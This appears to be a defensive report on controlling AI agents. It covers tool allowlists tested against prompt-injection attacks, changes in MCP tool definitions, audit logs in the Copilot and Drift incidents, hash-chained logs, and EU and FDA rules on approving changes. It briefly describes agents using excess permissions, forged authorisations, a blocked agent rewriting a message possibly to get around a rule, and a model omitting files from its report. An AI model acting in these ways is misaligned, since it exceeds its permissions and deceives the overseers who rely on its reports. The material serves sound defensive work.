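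In *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, Iyer and Babu (2026) apply the restriction earlier, by hiding a dangerous tool until a trusted step has established that its use is authorised. An email agent, for example, sees `send_email` only after it has confirmed the recipient. They ran 240 attacks on each of seven models and compared their method with an older one that shows only the tools needed next but ignores risk. Each model made the dangerous call in 25% of the attacks under the older method and in none under the new one. All seven still completed every task that legitimately needed a dangerous tool under the new method.

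Seven very different models are unlikely to resist attacks equally well, so the identical 25% probably reflects the test more than the models. It equals the share of tasks in which the older method showed the dangerous tool too early. The harness also forced models to pick a tool where it could, which may have left them little chance to refuse. Iyer and Babu also wrote the tasks and attacks. Their experiment confirms that a model can't use a tool the harness withholds, but it can't show how many real attacks depend on such tools.

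The protection also depends on the authorisation being genuine. When an attack could forge the confirmation, the rate of dangerous calls returned to 25%. The method also doesn't check arguments, so once `issue_refund` is available, it does not restrict the recipient or the amount.

### Counting wrongful refusals

An allowlist that refused every call would stop every attack, so its error rate on legitimate calls matters as much as its safety score. In Iyer and Babu's method, that rate depends on one setting, λ. The method gives each possible route to the goal a score and chooses the lowest:

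score = number of steps + λ × total risk

The method scores each route as its number of calls plus λ times its risk, and picks the route with the lowest score. A dangerous tool has a risk of 4, and a harmless one has a risk of 0. Suppose an agent could finish a task with one dangerous call or four harmless ones. If λ is 0.5, the dangerous route scores 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3 and the harmless one scores 4. The method picks the dangerous route, then withholds its tool because nobody has authorised it, and the task fails. If λ is 2, the scores are 9 and 4, so the agent takes the harmless route. In the experiment, the lower setting wrongly blocked half of the tasks that required authorisation, and the higher setting blocked none.

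ToolFence refused none of 227 legitimate calls in Li and colleagues' test of its rules. That is encouraging, but a system that wrongly refused 1.3% of legitimate calls would still have about a 5% chance of the same result. The refund agent makes about four calls per conversation, so at that rate about 5% of conversations (1 − 0.987⁴) would contain at least one wrongful refusal. At 400 conversations an hour, staff would need to help about 20 customers an hour.

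The shop can estimate the real rate before it enforces a new rule by applying the rule to last month's recorded calls and having an employee review the ones it would have refused. Once the rule is live, the harness should return an error message stating that the call is forbidden and that the model should pass the customer to a person. A vague error might lead the agent to try a different tool, as the temporary errors did in Yang and colleagues' tests.

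### Fixed lists and lists written for each task

A fixed allowlist suits the refund agent. Its customers make only a few kinds of request, a colleague can read all the rules in a few minutes, and the team can include the list in the release record and test it with the same evals as the prompt. A general assistant that both books flights and sorts files is harder to restrict this way. A list that covered all its work would allow too much for any one task, and Zhang and colleagues' agents tended to use whatever extra permissions they had.

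Permissions written for each task can be much narrower, but they can also leave out something the agent needs. In the ASB test, Li and colleagues stopped ToolFence from adding permissions during a task. The agent then completed 35.8% of tasks under attack, compared with 44.3% with the full system and 40.1% with no defence. Attacks succeeded about as often with or without this restriction, so on this benchmark, adding permissions helped the agent complete more tasks without noticeably weakening its protection.

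The drawback is that a model writes such a list and no person reviews it before the agent uses it. The model may also write a different list for the same request next time. Replacing the model or rewording its prompt can change what the agent is allowed to do, so the model and its prompt both belong in the agent release.

The shop could combine the two approaches by having people review a fixed list of tools and allowing a model only to remove tools from it. When a customer asks where a parcel is, the agent could then use only `read_order`. If the model makes a mistake, the agent may lack a tool it needs, but it can't gain one that the reviewers left out.

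### When an approved tool changes

The allowlist itself needs change control. Suppose the shop wants to add `search_customers` so that people can get help without an order number. The tool only reads data, but the agent can already send email, so it could look up one customer's address and send it to another. Reviewers therefore have to consider a new tool together with those already on the list. Surapani and colleagues recommend a new approval both when a team adds a tool and when a supplier changes the definition of an existing one.

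Suppliers often change tool definitions. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) gives an example from Desktop Commander, a tool server that lets agents run commands on a computer. In version 0.1.34, the tool for running commands accepted a command and a time limit. Version 0.1.35 also let the agent choose the shell, the program that interprets the command. All the old calls still worked, so an ordinary compatibility test would have passed. But a safety rule written for one shell may give the wrong result for the same command in another.

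Ameur and colleagues examined 604 releases of 39 MCP servers and found 1,197 cases in which a tool's permitted arguments had changed. In 580 of these, every old call remained valid, and 412 of the 580 also allowed something new. Many of the additions were minor, but at least 76 affected what the tool acted on, where it sent data or how it ran. Most of those came from two packages. Ameur and colleagues also checked eight programs that connect agents to tools or scan those tools. They found none that asks for a new approval when a tool's permitted arguments widen, though they could not determine this for two.

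The shop can protect itself by pinning each tool definition. It stores the approved text with the agent release, and the harness checks the supplier's current definition against that text by comparing hashes, as it does for the system prompt. If the two differ, the tool stays unavailable until someone has reviewed the change and rerun the evals.

This can take a lot of reviewing. For the releases that Ameur and colleagues compared, pinning the full definitions would have required 2,004 new approvals, and pinning only the arguments would have required 1,197. Their own rule, which requires approval only when a change might allow something new, would have required 645. But that rule doesn't cover changes to descriptions, which the model uses to work out when and how to use a tool. A supplier could therefore change an agent's behaviour, by accident or on purpose, by rewording a description. With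 only three tools, the shop can review every change.

A tool's behaviour can change even when its definition is pinned. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) describes a call to GitHub's MCP server that creates a code repository without stating whether it should be private. Version 1.4 of the server makes the repository private and version 1.3 makes it public, so if a company rolls the server back, a call that used to keep code private will publish it. The harness can prevent this by stating the privacy setting in every call. The tool's definition also changed between these two versions, but the paper found another server whose behaviour changed while its definition stayed the same.

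The server behind a name can also change. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, studied the public MCP registry, which does not keep versions of tool definitions. Of 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 370 (4.2%) had moved their address to a different host while keeping their name. Some of these moves were probably routine changes of hosting company, but the shop should pin the server's address too, so that it finds out about a move before sending customer data to the new host.

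If the supplier runs the tool on its own servers, the tool may change even when its version number doesn't. *ProbeID* (2026) repeatedly sent the same test requests to tools on 16 servers. From day 22 onward, seven tools gave different results from those at the start, although every server still reported the same version. Such a change may be harmless, but it is a reason to test the tool again.

*ProbeID* also tested blocking tools whose behaviour no longer matched the original record. In a simulation where suppliers changed their tools after approval, this cut corrupted calls from 93 to 20, but the agents completed only 9 of 16 tasks, compared with 15 without the check. The shop could limit this loss by choosing a different response for each tool. If a daily test refund on a test account gives an unexpected result, the harness should disable `issue_refund` at once and send claims to the staff.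 An unexpected delivery status from `read_order` could just alert an engineer, because the agent could hardly help anyone without that tool.

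## Microsoft 365 Copilot and Salesloft Drift: finding out which data an agent touched

An allowlist limits the data an agent can reach. After an incident, a company also has to find out which data someone reached, so that it can warn the right customers and replace the right passwords. In 2025, Microsoft's audit log did not record some of the files Microsoft 365 Copilot had read. That summer, thieves used credentials from Salesloft's Drift chat agent to copy data from hundreds of companies, and several victims used logs to work out what had been taken.

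### Missing entries for Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's files. When an employee asks it to summarise a file, the company's audit log should show that Copilot opened the file for that person. On 4 July 2025 Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security-training company Pistachio, noticed that some of these entries were missing while he was testing a product that relied on the log. He writes in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* that the gap could occur by chance or a user could cause it on purpose. An employee about to join a competitor could therefore have read confidential files through Copilot without leaving the usual log entry.

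Korman reported the flaw at once. Copilot's behaviour had changed by 10 July, and Microsoft later told him that the full fix would come on 17 August. According to heise online's *AI assistant*, Michael Bargury, the founder of an AI start-up, had already described the flaw at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024.

Korman and Microsoft disagreed about whether to tell customers about the flaw. Korman expected Microsoft to assign it a CVE number, which would list it in a public catalogue. In the reply he quotes, Microsoft said it issues these numbers when customers must act to stay protected, and this fix would reach them automatically. Korman objected that this was not Microsoft's policy. According to heise online, the company had promised a year earlier to issue numbers for critical cloud flaws even when customers had nothing to install. Microsoft replied that it had rated this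 flaw "important", not "critical". Korman concedes that the refusal fits the policy for that rating but disagrees with the policy. On 14 August Microsoft told him it had no plans to disclose the flaw.

Microsoft's reasoning applies to a flaw whose effects end when it is fixed, but this fix made new entries reliable and left earlier logs incomplete. If a hospital had searched its log in June 2025 and concluded that no employee had opened a certain patient's file, it would need to know about the flaw to realise that the conclusion might be wrong. Korman doesn't estimate how many entries are missing, and the number may be small, but customers who don't know about the gap have no reason to look for other evidence.

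Microsoft had a similar problem with Copilot Studio, its product for building agents. Datadog Security Labs found that from at least 29 August to 25 September 2025, the product did not log certain changes to agents' sharing, authentication, logging and publication. Microsoft fixed this by 5 October, but two of the four affected kinds of log entry later became unreliable again. During such a gap, someone could change who can use an agent without leaving the expected record. Later in October, Microsoft began adding entries to its main audit log when administrators deploy, update or reconfigure Copilot agents (Microsoft, 2025).

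Logging can break after a change, so it needs its own regression test. The online shop could have its refund agent look up a test order every hour, and could alert an engineer if the lookup is missing from the audit log.

### How Drift's customers traced the theft

Drift is a chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. Many of them used OAuth tokens to connect it to Salesforce, where they keep sales and support records. According to the *Trust Center* of Clari/Salesloft, which owns Drift, an attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025, then entered Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens. The attacker used these tokens, not a fault in the agent, to connect to customers' accounts.

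Google's advisory, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), dates the thefts from 8 August to at least 18 August. The attacker exported large amounts of data and searched it for passwords and cloud keys. CyberScoop reported hundreds of victims in *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*. Larsen told CyberScoop that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, according to Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration*. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August.

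The attacker deleted the query jobs, which are Salesforce's records of requested exports, but the separate logs survived. Larsen and colleagues advised victims to check several of them:

| Record | What a victim could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Logins by the Drift app | When someone used the token, and from which internet address |
| Event Monitoring logs | What the Drift account did, including API calls and exports |
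| Query events | The text of each query, and so which records and fields it requested |
| Salesforce's support staff | The specific queries that the attacker ran |

Not every customer had all of these. According to Salesforce, its default logs help customers spot unusual logins and changes to settings, while detailed records of API calls, report exports and downloads come with an add-on. A company without the add-on could see that someone had logged in as Drift but might have to ask Salesforce what they did next.

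The IP address mattered because the token was genuine. Clari/Salesloft gave customers a list of the addresses Drift's servers use and told them to treat a successful connection from any other address as suspect.

Cloudflare (2025), which runs internet infrastructure, published an unusually detailed timeline of the theft of its Salesforce data. The attacker logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account at 22:14:08 on 12 August and one second later requested a list of the kinds of data it held. Over the next few days, the attacker counted accounts and users, studied how support staff handled cases and checked how many requests Salesforce would allow. The export began at 11:11:56 on 17 August and took just over three minutes. The attacker then deleted the export job, but Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from what it calls "residual logs".

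Cloudflare established that the attacker had taken the text of support cases but no attachments, so its staff searched that text for secrets. They found 104 Cloudflare API tokens and replaced them all. Zscaler, a security company, named 19 fields that the attacker had taken from its support cases, and it also ruled out attachments. Elastic, a software company, asked Drift and other suppliers for more logs or information to work out whether the incident had affected it. Companies with good logs are probably more likely to publish such accounts, so a typical victim may have learned less.

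### What an entry has to contain

An auditor must be able to learn from the log what happened, in what context, whether it followed the rules and who was responsible, and must have reason to trust the log. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sets out these five conditions and shows that one missing field can make an audit fail. If the shop's log omits approvals, for example, nobody can use it to check whether employees approved all refunds above $50.

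Suppose release 16 of the refund agent includes the $50 cap and the tokens that name both the customer and the agent. The refund service could write this entry for a broken kettle:

```
entry           58213
time            2026-12-04 14:33:07.412 UTC
agent release   refund-agent 16
user            customer-2207, signed in
task            conversation 90417: damaged goods
call ID         90417-3
tool            issue_refund v7
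arguments       order=7316, amount=38.00
records read    order 7316: owner, price paid,
                earlier refunds, card reference
changes         order 7316: total refunded 0.00 -> 38.00
                payment 20558: created
decision        allow, under refund rules v12
                order belongs to customer-2207: yes
                total refunds within price paid: yes
                amount within $50 cap: yes
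                employee approval: not required
result          payment company accepted the refund
previous hash   9c41...e07b
```

The release number identifies the exact model, prompt and tool definitions. The conversation number links this refund to the order lookup before it and the email after it. The entry also lists the records that the service read, because the same query may return different records later, as a query for "orders placed this week" would after a month. Cloudflare needed only the query because the attacker had taken the text of all its cases.

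The log also needs to include refused calls. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, is blocked by a policy check, rewrites the message and gets a person's approval. If the log contains only the final email, an auditor can't tell whether the agent corrected a mistake or found a way around the rule.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes also recording which documents the agent retrieved and, when one agent passes work to another, which agent made the request and which received it. The proposal leaves out the model's reasoning because its form varies between models, it may contain private information, and some suppliers' contracts may forbid customers to log it.

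Separate fields make a log much easier to search. In a simulated incident, Bindschaedler and colleagues searched an ordinary text log for a particular safety check and got 79 matches, only one of which was relevant. Searching the proper field returned only the relevant entry. They had designed both the incident and the searches, so the gap may be smaller in practice. With separate fields, the shop's staff could select a week's entries in which "records read" includes an address and list the customers.

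### Where to keep the log

The log has to come from the software that carries out the request. The shop should not rely on the agent to report what it did, because a model can leave a file out of its summary.

A log in the harness is not enough either, as the Drift case shows. The attacker connected to Salesforce without going through the chat agent, so a log of Drift's conversations would not have shown which records were stolen. Salesforce answered the queries, so it could record them no matter who held the token.

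The log was supposed to record Copilot's access under a different entry type from the one it uses when a person opens a file directly. Pistachio considers this correct, because the employee had not opened the file personally. But it meant that when the Copilot entry was missing, there was no ordinary entry to show the access either. If the file store had also logged every read, naming both Copilot and the employee, that second entry would probably have exposed the gap.

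A data source such as the order database can log the token and the query itself, but it can record the agent's release number and the customer's request only if the harness sends them. The harness and the database should each write a log entry with the same call ID. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) describes a checking service that uses such identifiers to match requests with their records. Its records also contain the call's input, the result of every rule and the policy version.

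The shop can compare the harness's log with the refund service's log every night. If the service has an entry that the harness lacks, someone may have used the agent's credential elsewhere, as the Drift attacker did. If the harness recorded a successful refund that the service did not, the service's logging is faulty. *Mandato* (2026) proposes a harsher test, which has no results yet. Researchers would deliberately restart the logging software or cut off the service that makes decisions, then count how many of the calls that got through were logged, treating anything below 100% as a defect.

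The refund service can also act only after it has saved a log entry. It would first record that it is about to pay $38, then contact the payment company, then add the result. If the server crashes halfway, staff can use the unfinished entry to find the payment they need to check. However, refunds stop whenever the log is unavailable. That is acceptable because a customer can wait an hour for a refund, but a hospital might choose differently for an agent that looks up allergies.

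### Detecting changes to the log

Anyone with enough access to an ordinary log can edit it to hide a theft or a mistake. Only two of the approaches that Nian and colleagues surveyed offered any protection against undetected edits. The usual protection is a chain of hashes, in which each entry contains the hash of the previous entry.

A real log would use a function such as SHA-256, which turns any text into a string of 64 characters. This example uses a toy function that is easier to check by hand. It multiplies the previous hash by 3, adds the refund in dollars and keeps the last two digits. The first entry has no previous hash, so the function uses 0 instead.

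| Entry | Refund | Calculation | Hash | Hash if someone changes $50 to $5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $38 | 0 × 3 + 38 = 38 | 38 | 38 |
| 2 | $50 | 38 × 3 + 50 = 164 | 64 | 19 |
| 3 | $20 | 64 × 3 + 20 = 212 | 12 | 77 |

Suppose a dishonest employee changes the $50 refund to $5. Recalculating the hash for entry 2 now gives 19, but the log still contains 64. If the employee replaces the 64 as well, entry 3 no longer matches, so the employee has to recalculate every later hash. The shop can detect even that if it regularly sends the latest hash to an outside auditor, because the auditor has 12 on file and the altered log ends in 77.

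The toy version is easy to cheat because entry 2 would have the same hash with a refund of $150 as with $50. Nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same SHA-256 hash.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 simulated events at ten positions. None of the changes could be detected in a plain log. A hash chain detected every swap of two entries and nine of ten edits and deletions. It missed changes to the last entry because no later entry contained its hash. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) reports the same weakness: its signed chain detected altered entries but not deletions from the end, because nothing recorded how long the chain should be. If the shop sends the auditor the number of entries along with the latest hash, the auditor can detect these changes too, except in entries written since the last message.

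*Agent Flight Recorder* closes this gap by combining the hashes of every 100 events into one summary hash with a Merkle tree. It also publishes a hash for each batch on a blockchain, a public record that no single company controls. Publishing the hashes exposed a trick that the other methods missed, in which a company keeps two versions of its log, each with a valid chain, and shows a different one to each party. Publishing would cost about $2.30 per 100,000 events on a cheap network and $6,885 on the main Ethereum network. The shop has little need to publish its hashes. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain and storage that nobody can overwrite sufficient for internal audits, and recommend the blockchain for disputes between companies that have not agreed on a neutral party.

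A hash chain cannot prove that a log is complete or that its entries are true. If Microsoft had chained Copilot's audit log, every hash could have matched even though the file accesses were missing. An attacker who takes over the logging server can write false entries with correct hashes, so the chain protects only the entries recorded before the takeover.

A crash can also erase recent entries before the server saves them permanently. In *Governed MCP* (2026), adding a record to the chain took less than a microsecond, but permanently saving the latest hash at each decision would have taken about a millisecond, so the design put off that step. The refund agent makes about 1,600 calls an hour, so saving the hash at every call would add less than two seconds of work per hour, which the shop can easily accept.

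Missing logs are hard to replace. Nian and colleagues tested a method that hides a statistical signal in each agent's writing. In teams of four to six agents, the method traced 82% to 87% of the tokens in the final text to the right agent. This could help show which agent wrote a leaked email, but not which customer records that agent had read.

### Time and storage

Nian and colleagues built Aegis, a program that checks and records each tool call, and measured the delay it added. Before a tool ran, Aegis extracted the text from the call's arguments, sent it to a checking service, scanned it for signs of danger and applied the company's rules. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 1% of delays were longer than 23.1 milliseconds. Customers would not notice these delays, because a model usually takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond.

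Aegis also signed its records and linked them in a hash chain, but the published timing figure does not separate recording from checking. Wrongful refusals may be a more serious problem than the delay, since Aegis stopped all 48 attacks in a prepared set but also flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. Nian and colleagues have not yet fully audited a live system, and independent tests would strengthen their case.

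Recording alone is much faster. *Agent Flight Recorder* took a median of 48 microseconds per event and used 512 bytes. Plain logging, which lacks the extra protection, took 20 microseconds and used 272 bytes. Preparing each batch of 100 events for publication took about 30 milliseconds, but a live system could do this in the background. Most of the events were simulated. The researchers also replayed 38 events from a real coding agent and saw a similar pattern, but that is a small sample.

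At 512 bytes per call, the refund agent would produce about 7 gigabytes a year even at full load day and night (1,600 × 24 × 365 × 512). Storage becomes expensive only if the shop also keeps everything the model read. An extra 20,000 bytes of messages and documents per call would bring the total to almost 290 gigabytes.

### Personal data in the log

A log that contains everything an agent read is a second copy of the company's most sensitive data. The Drift attacker searched support cases for secrets because customers sometimes paste passwords and keys into them. A log with the full text of those cases would expose the same secrets to anyone who stole it.

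The shop can avoid much of this by recording which fields the agent read without copying their contents. The log entry "Order 7316: delivery address" is enough to identify a customer who needs a warning, and the order database still has the address. Replacing the address with its hash would give only limited protection, because a thief can hash a list of known addresses until one matches.

Some contents, such as the exact text of an email, are worth keeping. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts them and stores them outside the chain, with a separate key for each event, so the company can let an auditor read three events without exposing the rest. This limit holds only while the company controls the process, because anyone who obtains a batch's key can derive the key for every event in it.

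Encryption also helps when a customer asks the shop to erase their data. Deleting an entry would break the chain, but destroying a key makes the encrypted text unreadable and leaves the hashes intact. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' design, destroying one event's key is not enough, because the company can recreate it from the batch key. The shop could instead give each customer a separate random key and destroy only that key. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not promise that destroying a key satisfies European privacy law, partly because the remaining entries may still identify someone. Other laws may require the shop to keep certain entries for a minimum period.

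### Records nobody reads

Cloudflare could reconstruct the theft from its logs, but it did not begin responding until 23 August, when Salesforce and Salesloft notified it. The attacker had first logged in on 12 August and taken the data on 17 August. An alert on the first login, which came from an address that did not belong to Drift, would have given staff more than four days to disable the token before the export.

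Cloudflare now recommends monitoring for large exports and logins from unfamiliar locations. In a big company, many of these are legitimate, and staff who receive dozens of false alarms a day will start to ignore them. The refund agent is easier to monitor because it does so little. Only the harness's servers should use its credentials, and each conversation should involve one customer's orders. A violation of either rule could trigger an alert, with few false alarms. *Agent Trust Infrastructure* includes a comparable rule that flags, but does not block, a request that reads private data from two offices.

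Reading every log entry cannot replace these rules, because at full load the refund agent would produce 38,400 entries a day, and an employee who spent ten seconds on each would need more than 100 hours. Staff could instead check 20 random entries a week against the payment company's records and customers' orders. They could also practise on a made-up incident, such as a leaked address, and time how long it takes to list every customer affected. If the log lacks a field they need, they can add it in time for a real incident.

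## The EU AI Act and US medical-device rules: which changes need new approval

The online shop can decide how to test a new release of its refund agent and how long to keep the logs, but a company whose agent ranks job applicants or interprets heart recordings will have less choice. The EU's AI Act and the rules of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) both require certain systems to pass an assessment before people use them. A later change can require a new assessment, but both sets of rules let a company avoid this for some changes by planning them in advance.

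### Which agents count as high-risk in the EU

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Some are high-risk because they serve a purpose listed in Annex III of the Act, such as employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement or critical infrastructure (National Law Review, 2026). Others are high-risk because they are part of products that already need an outside safety check, such as many medical devices.

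Paying refunds is not on the list, so the refund agent is not high-risk, however much money it could lose. If the shop also built a hiring agent to read and rank applications for warehouse jobs, that agent would be high-risk. The refund agent would become high-risk too if the shop let it assess customers' credit so it could offer payment by instalments.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes a company that gives all its employees a general-purpose assistant. The recruitment staff use it to summarise CVs and sometimes to compare applicants, but they still rank candidates themselves. CERRE considers it unclear whether this makes the company responsible for a high-risk system. Agents add another difficulty because an agent with a broad task may start doing high-risk work that nobody assigned to it.

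On 19 May 2026, the European Commission opened a consultation on draft guidelines for classifying high-risk AI systems, according to William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026). The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the draft treats agents as high-risk if they coordinate linked actions that serve a high-risk purpose. Under that reading, a company could not avoid the rules by splitting its hiring process among several agents whose individual tasks look harmless.

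### What counts as a substantial modification

The AI Act calls a change that requires a new assessment a "substantial modification". The definition in the European Commission's *Article 3* covers changes made after a system goes on the market or into use. The change must be "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment", which shows that the system meets the high-risk requirements. It must also either affect compliance with those requirements or result in "a modification to the intended purpose".

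Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, a high-risk system "shall undergo a new conformity assessment procedure in the event of a substantial modification". For every purpose in Annex III except biometrics, the provider (the company that develops the system and puts it into use under its own name) carries out the assessment itself, without waiting for an official. The shop would assess its own hiring agent and would be responsible if it got the assessment wrong.

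Article 43 makes an exception for systems that "continue to learn" after release. Changes to such a system do not need a new conformity assessment if the provider "pre-determined" them at the time of the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Annex IV requires this documentation to explain how the system will stay compliant after the planned changes, and to include signed and dated test reports.

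The exception for systems that learn does not clearly fit the hiring agent. Recital 128 describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", whereas people edit the agent's prompt and choose its model. The shop could instead rely on Article 3, whose definition of "substantial modification" excludes any change that the provider foresaw or planned, whether or not the system learns.

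The recital is also stricter than the definition in that it treats a system as new after any change that "may affect" compliance, while the definition requires an actual effect. Recitals help courts interpret a law but cannot override its articles, so the definition should prevail.

If the shop bought its hiring agent from another company and then substantially modified it, the shop would become the provider and take over the provider's duties. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, the original provider must then share technical documentation and known weaknesses, unless that provider clearly stated that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system.

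### Logs, and the dates when the duties begin

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* says high-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events". The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use.

The article specifies what logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who checked the result. The article has no such list for hiring agents, so a provider could arguably comply without recording which applicants' files the agent opened, although investigators would need that information after a leak.

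Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* reproduces the rule that providers must keep the logs they control for "at least six months". The European Commission's *Article 26* sets a similar duty for deployers, the organisations that use a system. Six months would have been enough for Cloudflare's investigation, but it might be too short for a fault like the gap in Microsoft 365 Copilot's log. That gap went unfixed for almost a year after a researcher described it publicly.

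None of these log duties applies yet. The July amendment postponed them, along with most other high-risk rules.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Definition of substantial modification (Article 3) | 2 February 2025 |
| New assessment after a substantial modification (Article 43) | 2 August 2026, but with little practical effect yet |
| Generating and keeping logs (Articles 12, 19 and 26), for purposes in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
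| The same log duties, for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

The amendment did not postpone the part of the Act that contains Article 43. But Article 43 requires providers to assess high-risk systems against requirements that do not apply until the later dates, so in December 2026 the shop has no applicable requirements to assess its hiring agent against.

Systems already in use when the high-risk rules begin to apply can remain exempt until they undergo "significant changes in their designs". Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes. Article 3 does not define this phrase, which differs from "substantial modification", so it is unclear whether a new prompt or model would count.

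This grace period gives companies a reason not to update old systems, even when an update would make them safer. The grace period may not last long for an agent that runs on a supplier's model, because the company has to change models when the supplier retires the old one.

### The FDA's predetermined change control plans

In the US, software that diagnoses or treats disease is generally a medical device, and the makers of most such software need the FDA's permission to sell it. Under the most common procedure, the maker needs a new clearance before making any change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, or any major change to its intended use.

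In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The maker can then carry out the changes in the plan without applying again. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

A plan has three parts. Suppose a company sells an agent that examines heart recordings and flags dangerous rhythms for a cardiologist. Its plan might contain the following:

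| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Description of the changes | Replace the model with a newer version from the same supplier, at most twice a year, to reduce false alarms |
| Method for making and testing them | Run both versions on the same unseen recordings. Release the new one only if it detects at least 95% of dangerous rhythms overall and 92% in each age group |
| Assessment of their effects | Fewer false alarms, but a risk of missing rare rhythms, so the test set includes extra examples of those |

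If the new model fails the test, the company cannot release it under the plan. The company also cannot lower the 92% minimum on its own, because the FDA approved that number as part of the plan.

The FDA accepted such a plan before the 2022 law. In February 2020 it authorised Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff capture ultrasound images of the heart, along with the maker's plan for future changes.

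An approved plan with weak tests can let an inadequate model through. Zhou (2026) observes in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* that official guidance on AI in health describes what companies must demonstrate but not how to test features built on language models. In the heart example, suppose the tests include 200 recordings of dangerous rhythms from one age group. A new model with a true detection rate of 90% would still reach the 92% minimum by chance about one time in five, and more test cases would lower that chance.

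The FDA reviews a plan before the maker can rely on it. In the EU, the shop would write the plan for its hiring agent and decide whether the plan was good enough. That is quicker, but perhaps nobody outside the shop would read the plan until something went wrong.

### Three changes under both sets of rules

The rules give a clear answer mainly when a change has no effect on results or gives the system a new purpose.

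| Change | Fairly clear | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded prompt | Correcting a spelling mistake that affects no results needs no approval. Telling the heart agent to recommend drugs does | An edit that keeps the purpose but shifts some results |
| New model version | A swap that follows an approved FDA plan and passes its tests needs no new application | Whether an EU provider can "foresee" a model that does not exist yet |
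| Newly permitted tool | A tool that gives the agent a new purpose needs approval, unless an EU provider had already assessed that use | A tool that adds data or speed for the same purpose |

Suppose the shop rewords its hiring agent's prompt to prefer applicants with recent experience. The agent's purpose stays the same, but it may now rank parents returning from leave lower. The AI Act sets no numerical threshold for when such a shift affects compliance. CERRE wants official guidance to include examples of changes that do and don't affect compliance and, where feasible, numerical thresholds. The FDA's test also requires judgement, because the device maker must decide whether an edit "could significantly affect" safety.

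Reading the edit often isn't enough for the company to tell how the law classifies the change, as Lin and Liu's "Professional Chef" experiment showed. The company would first have to run its evals on both versions, with separate scores for different groups of applicants.

CERRE discusses a supplier that replaces the model inside a hiring system, significantly changing the system's accuracy. Whether this is a substantial modification depends on whether the initial assessment anticipated it. A provider can make that assessment broad to cover more future changes, but a plan that allowed any newer model would make the assessment nearly meaningless. A more defensible plan would name the supplier, limit what may change and set minimum scores for each group. A better average score would not be enough, because it can hide negative flips, which are cases the old model got right and the new one gets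 wrong.

The FDA expects planned changes to be specific, so "adopt better models as they appear" would probably be too vague. Both sets of rules work poorly if a supplier changes a model without notice, because the company using it cannot test or report a change it doesn't know about. Once the EU's high-risk rules apply, a provider and its model supplier must agree in writing on what information and technical access the supplier will give. The provider could use that agreement to require notice of every change.

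**A newly permitted tool.** CERRE gives the example of a retailer whose system ranks outside applicants. The retailer starts using it to assess employees for promotion, feeds it attendance data and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. Together, these changes are likely to be a substantial modification if nobody assessed them beforehand. A tool that only books interviews is harder to classify. It doesn't change the system's purpose, but the tool's definition becomes part of the model's input and might affect the rankings, so the retailer would need to test for that too.

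A company might also make 50 prompt edits in a year, none of them substantial on its own, and end up with a very different agent. CERRE suggests checking periodically whether a series of updates has together become a substantial modification, but notes that this would add to companies' work. The shop could do this with little extra work by running its evals against the release it originally assessed as well as against the previous one.

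A planned change to one system can also disrupt another. CERRE describes a hypothetical hospital where one system estimates patients' risk before surgery and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The first system's provider releases a planned update that makes its estimates more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm system then receives a different range of estimates from the one its provider tested, and may perform worse even though nobody has changed it.

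Gradual rollout raises a legal problem because the AI Act exempts research and testing before release, but not "testing in real-world conditions". If the shop used a substantially modified hiring agent on 5% of real applicants, a regulator might regard that as using an unassessed system. The Act has a separate procedure for real-world tests, but it requires a registered plan, informed consent and official oversight, which is much more work than a normal 5% rollout. Shadow mode would be less risky for applicants.

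### Official advice on agents

The refund agent isn't covered by the EU AI Act's high-risk rules or the FDA's medical-device rules. If it serves customers in the EU, the law still requires the shop to tell them they are dealing with an AI system and to keep their personal data secure. These requirements don't specify how to approve a prompt edit or a new tool, and official guidance on that is mostly voluntary.

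Singapore's government published a non-binding framework for agents in January 2026. It advises companies to limit the tools and data an agent can reach, choose when a person must approve an action, and test agents before deployment. It also recommends restricting agents to approved services, a form of allowlist.

NIST's catalogue of security controls covers change control, least privilege and audit logs. US federal agencies must follow it, but it is voluntary for most private companies. In August 2025 NIST proposed adapting these controls to single agents and groups of agents.

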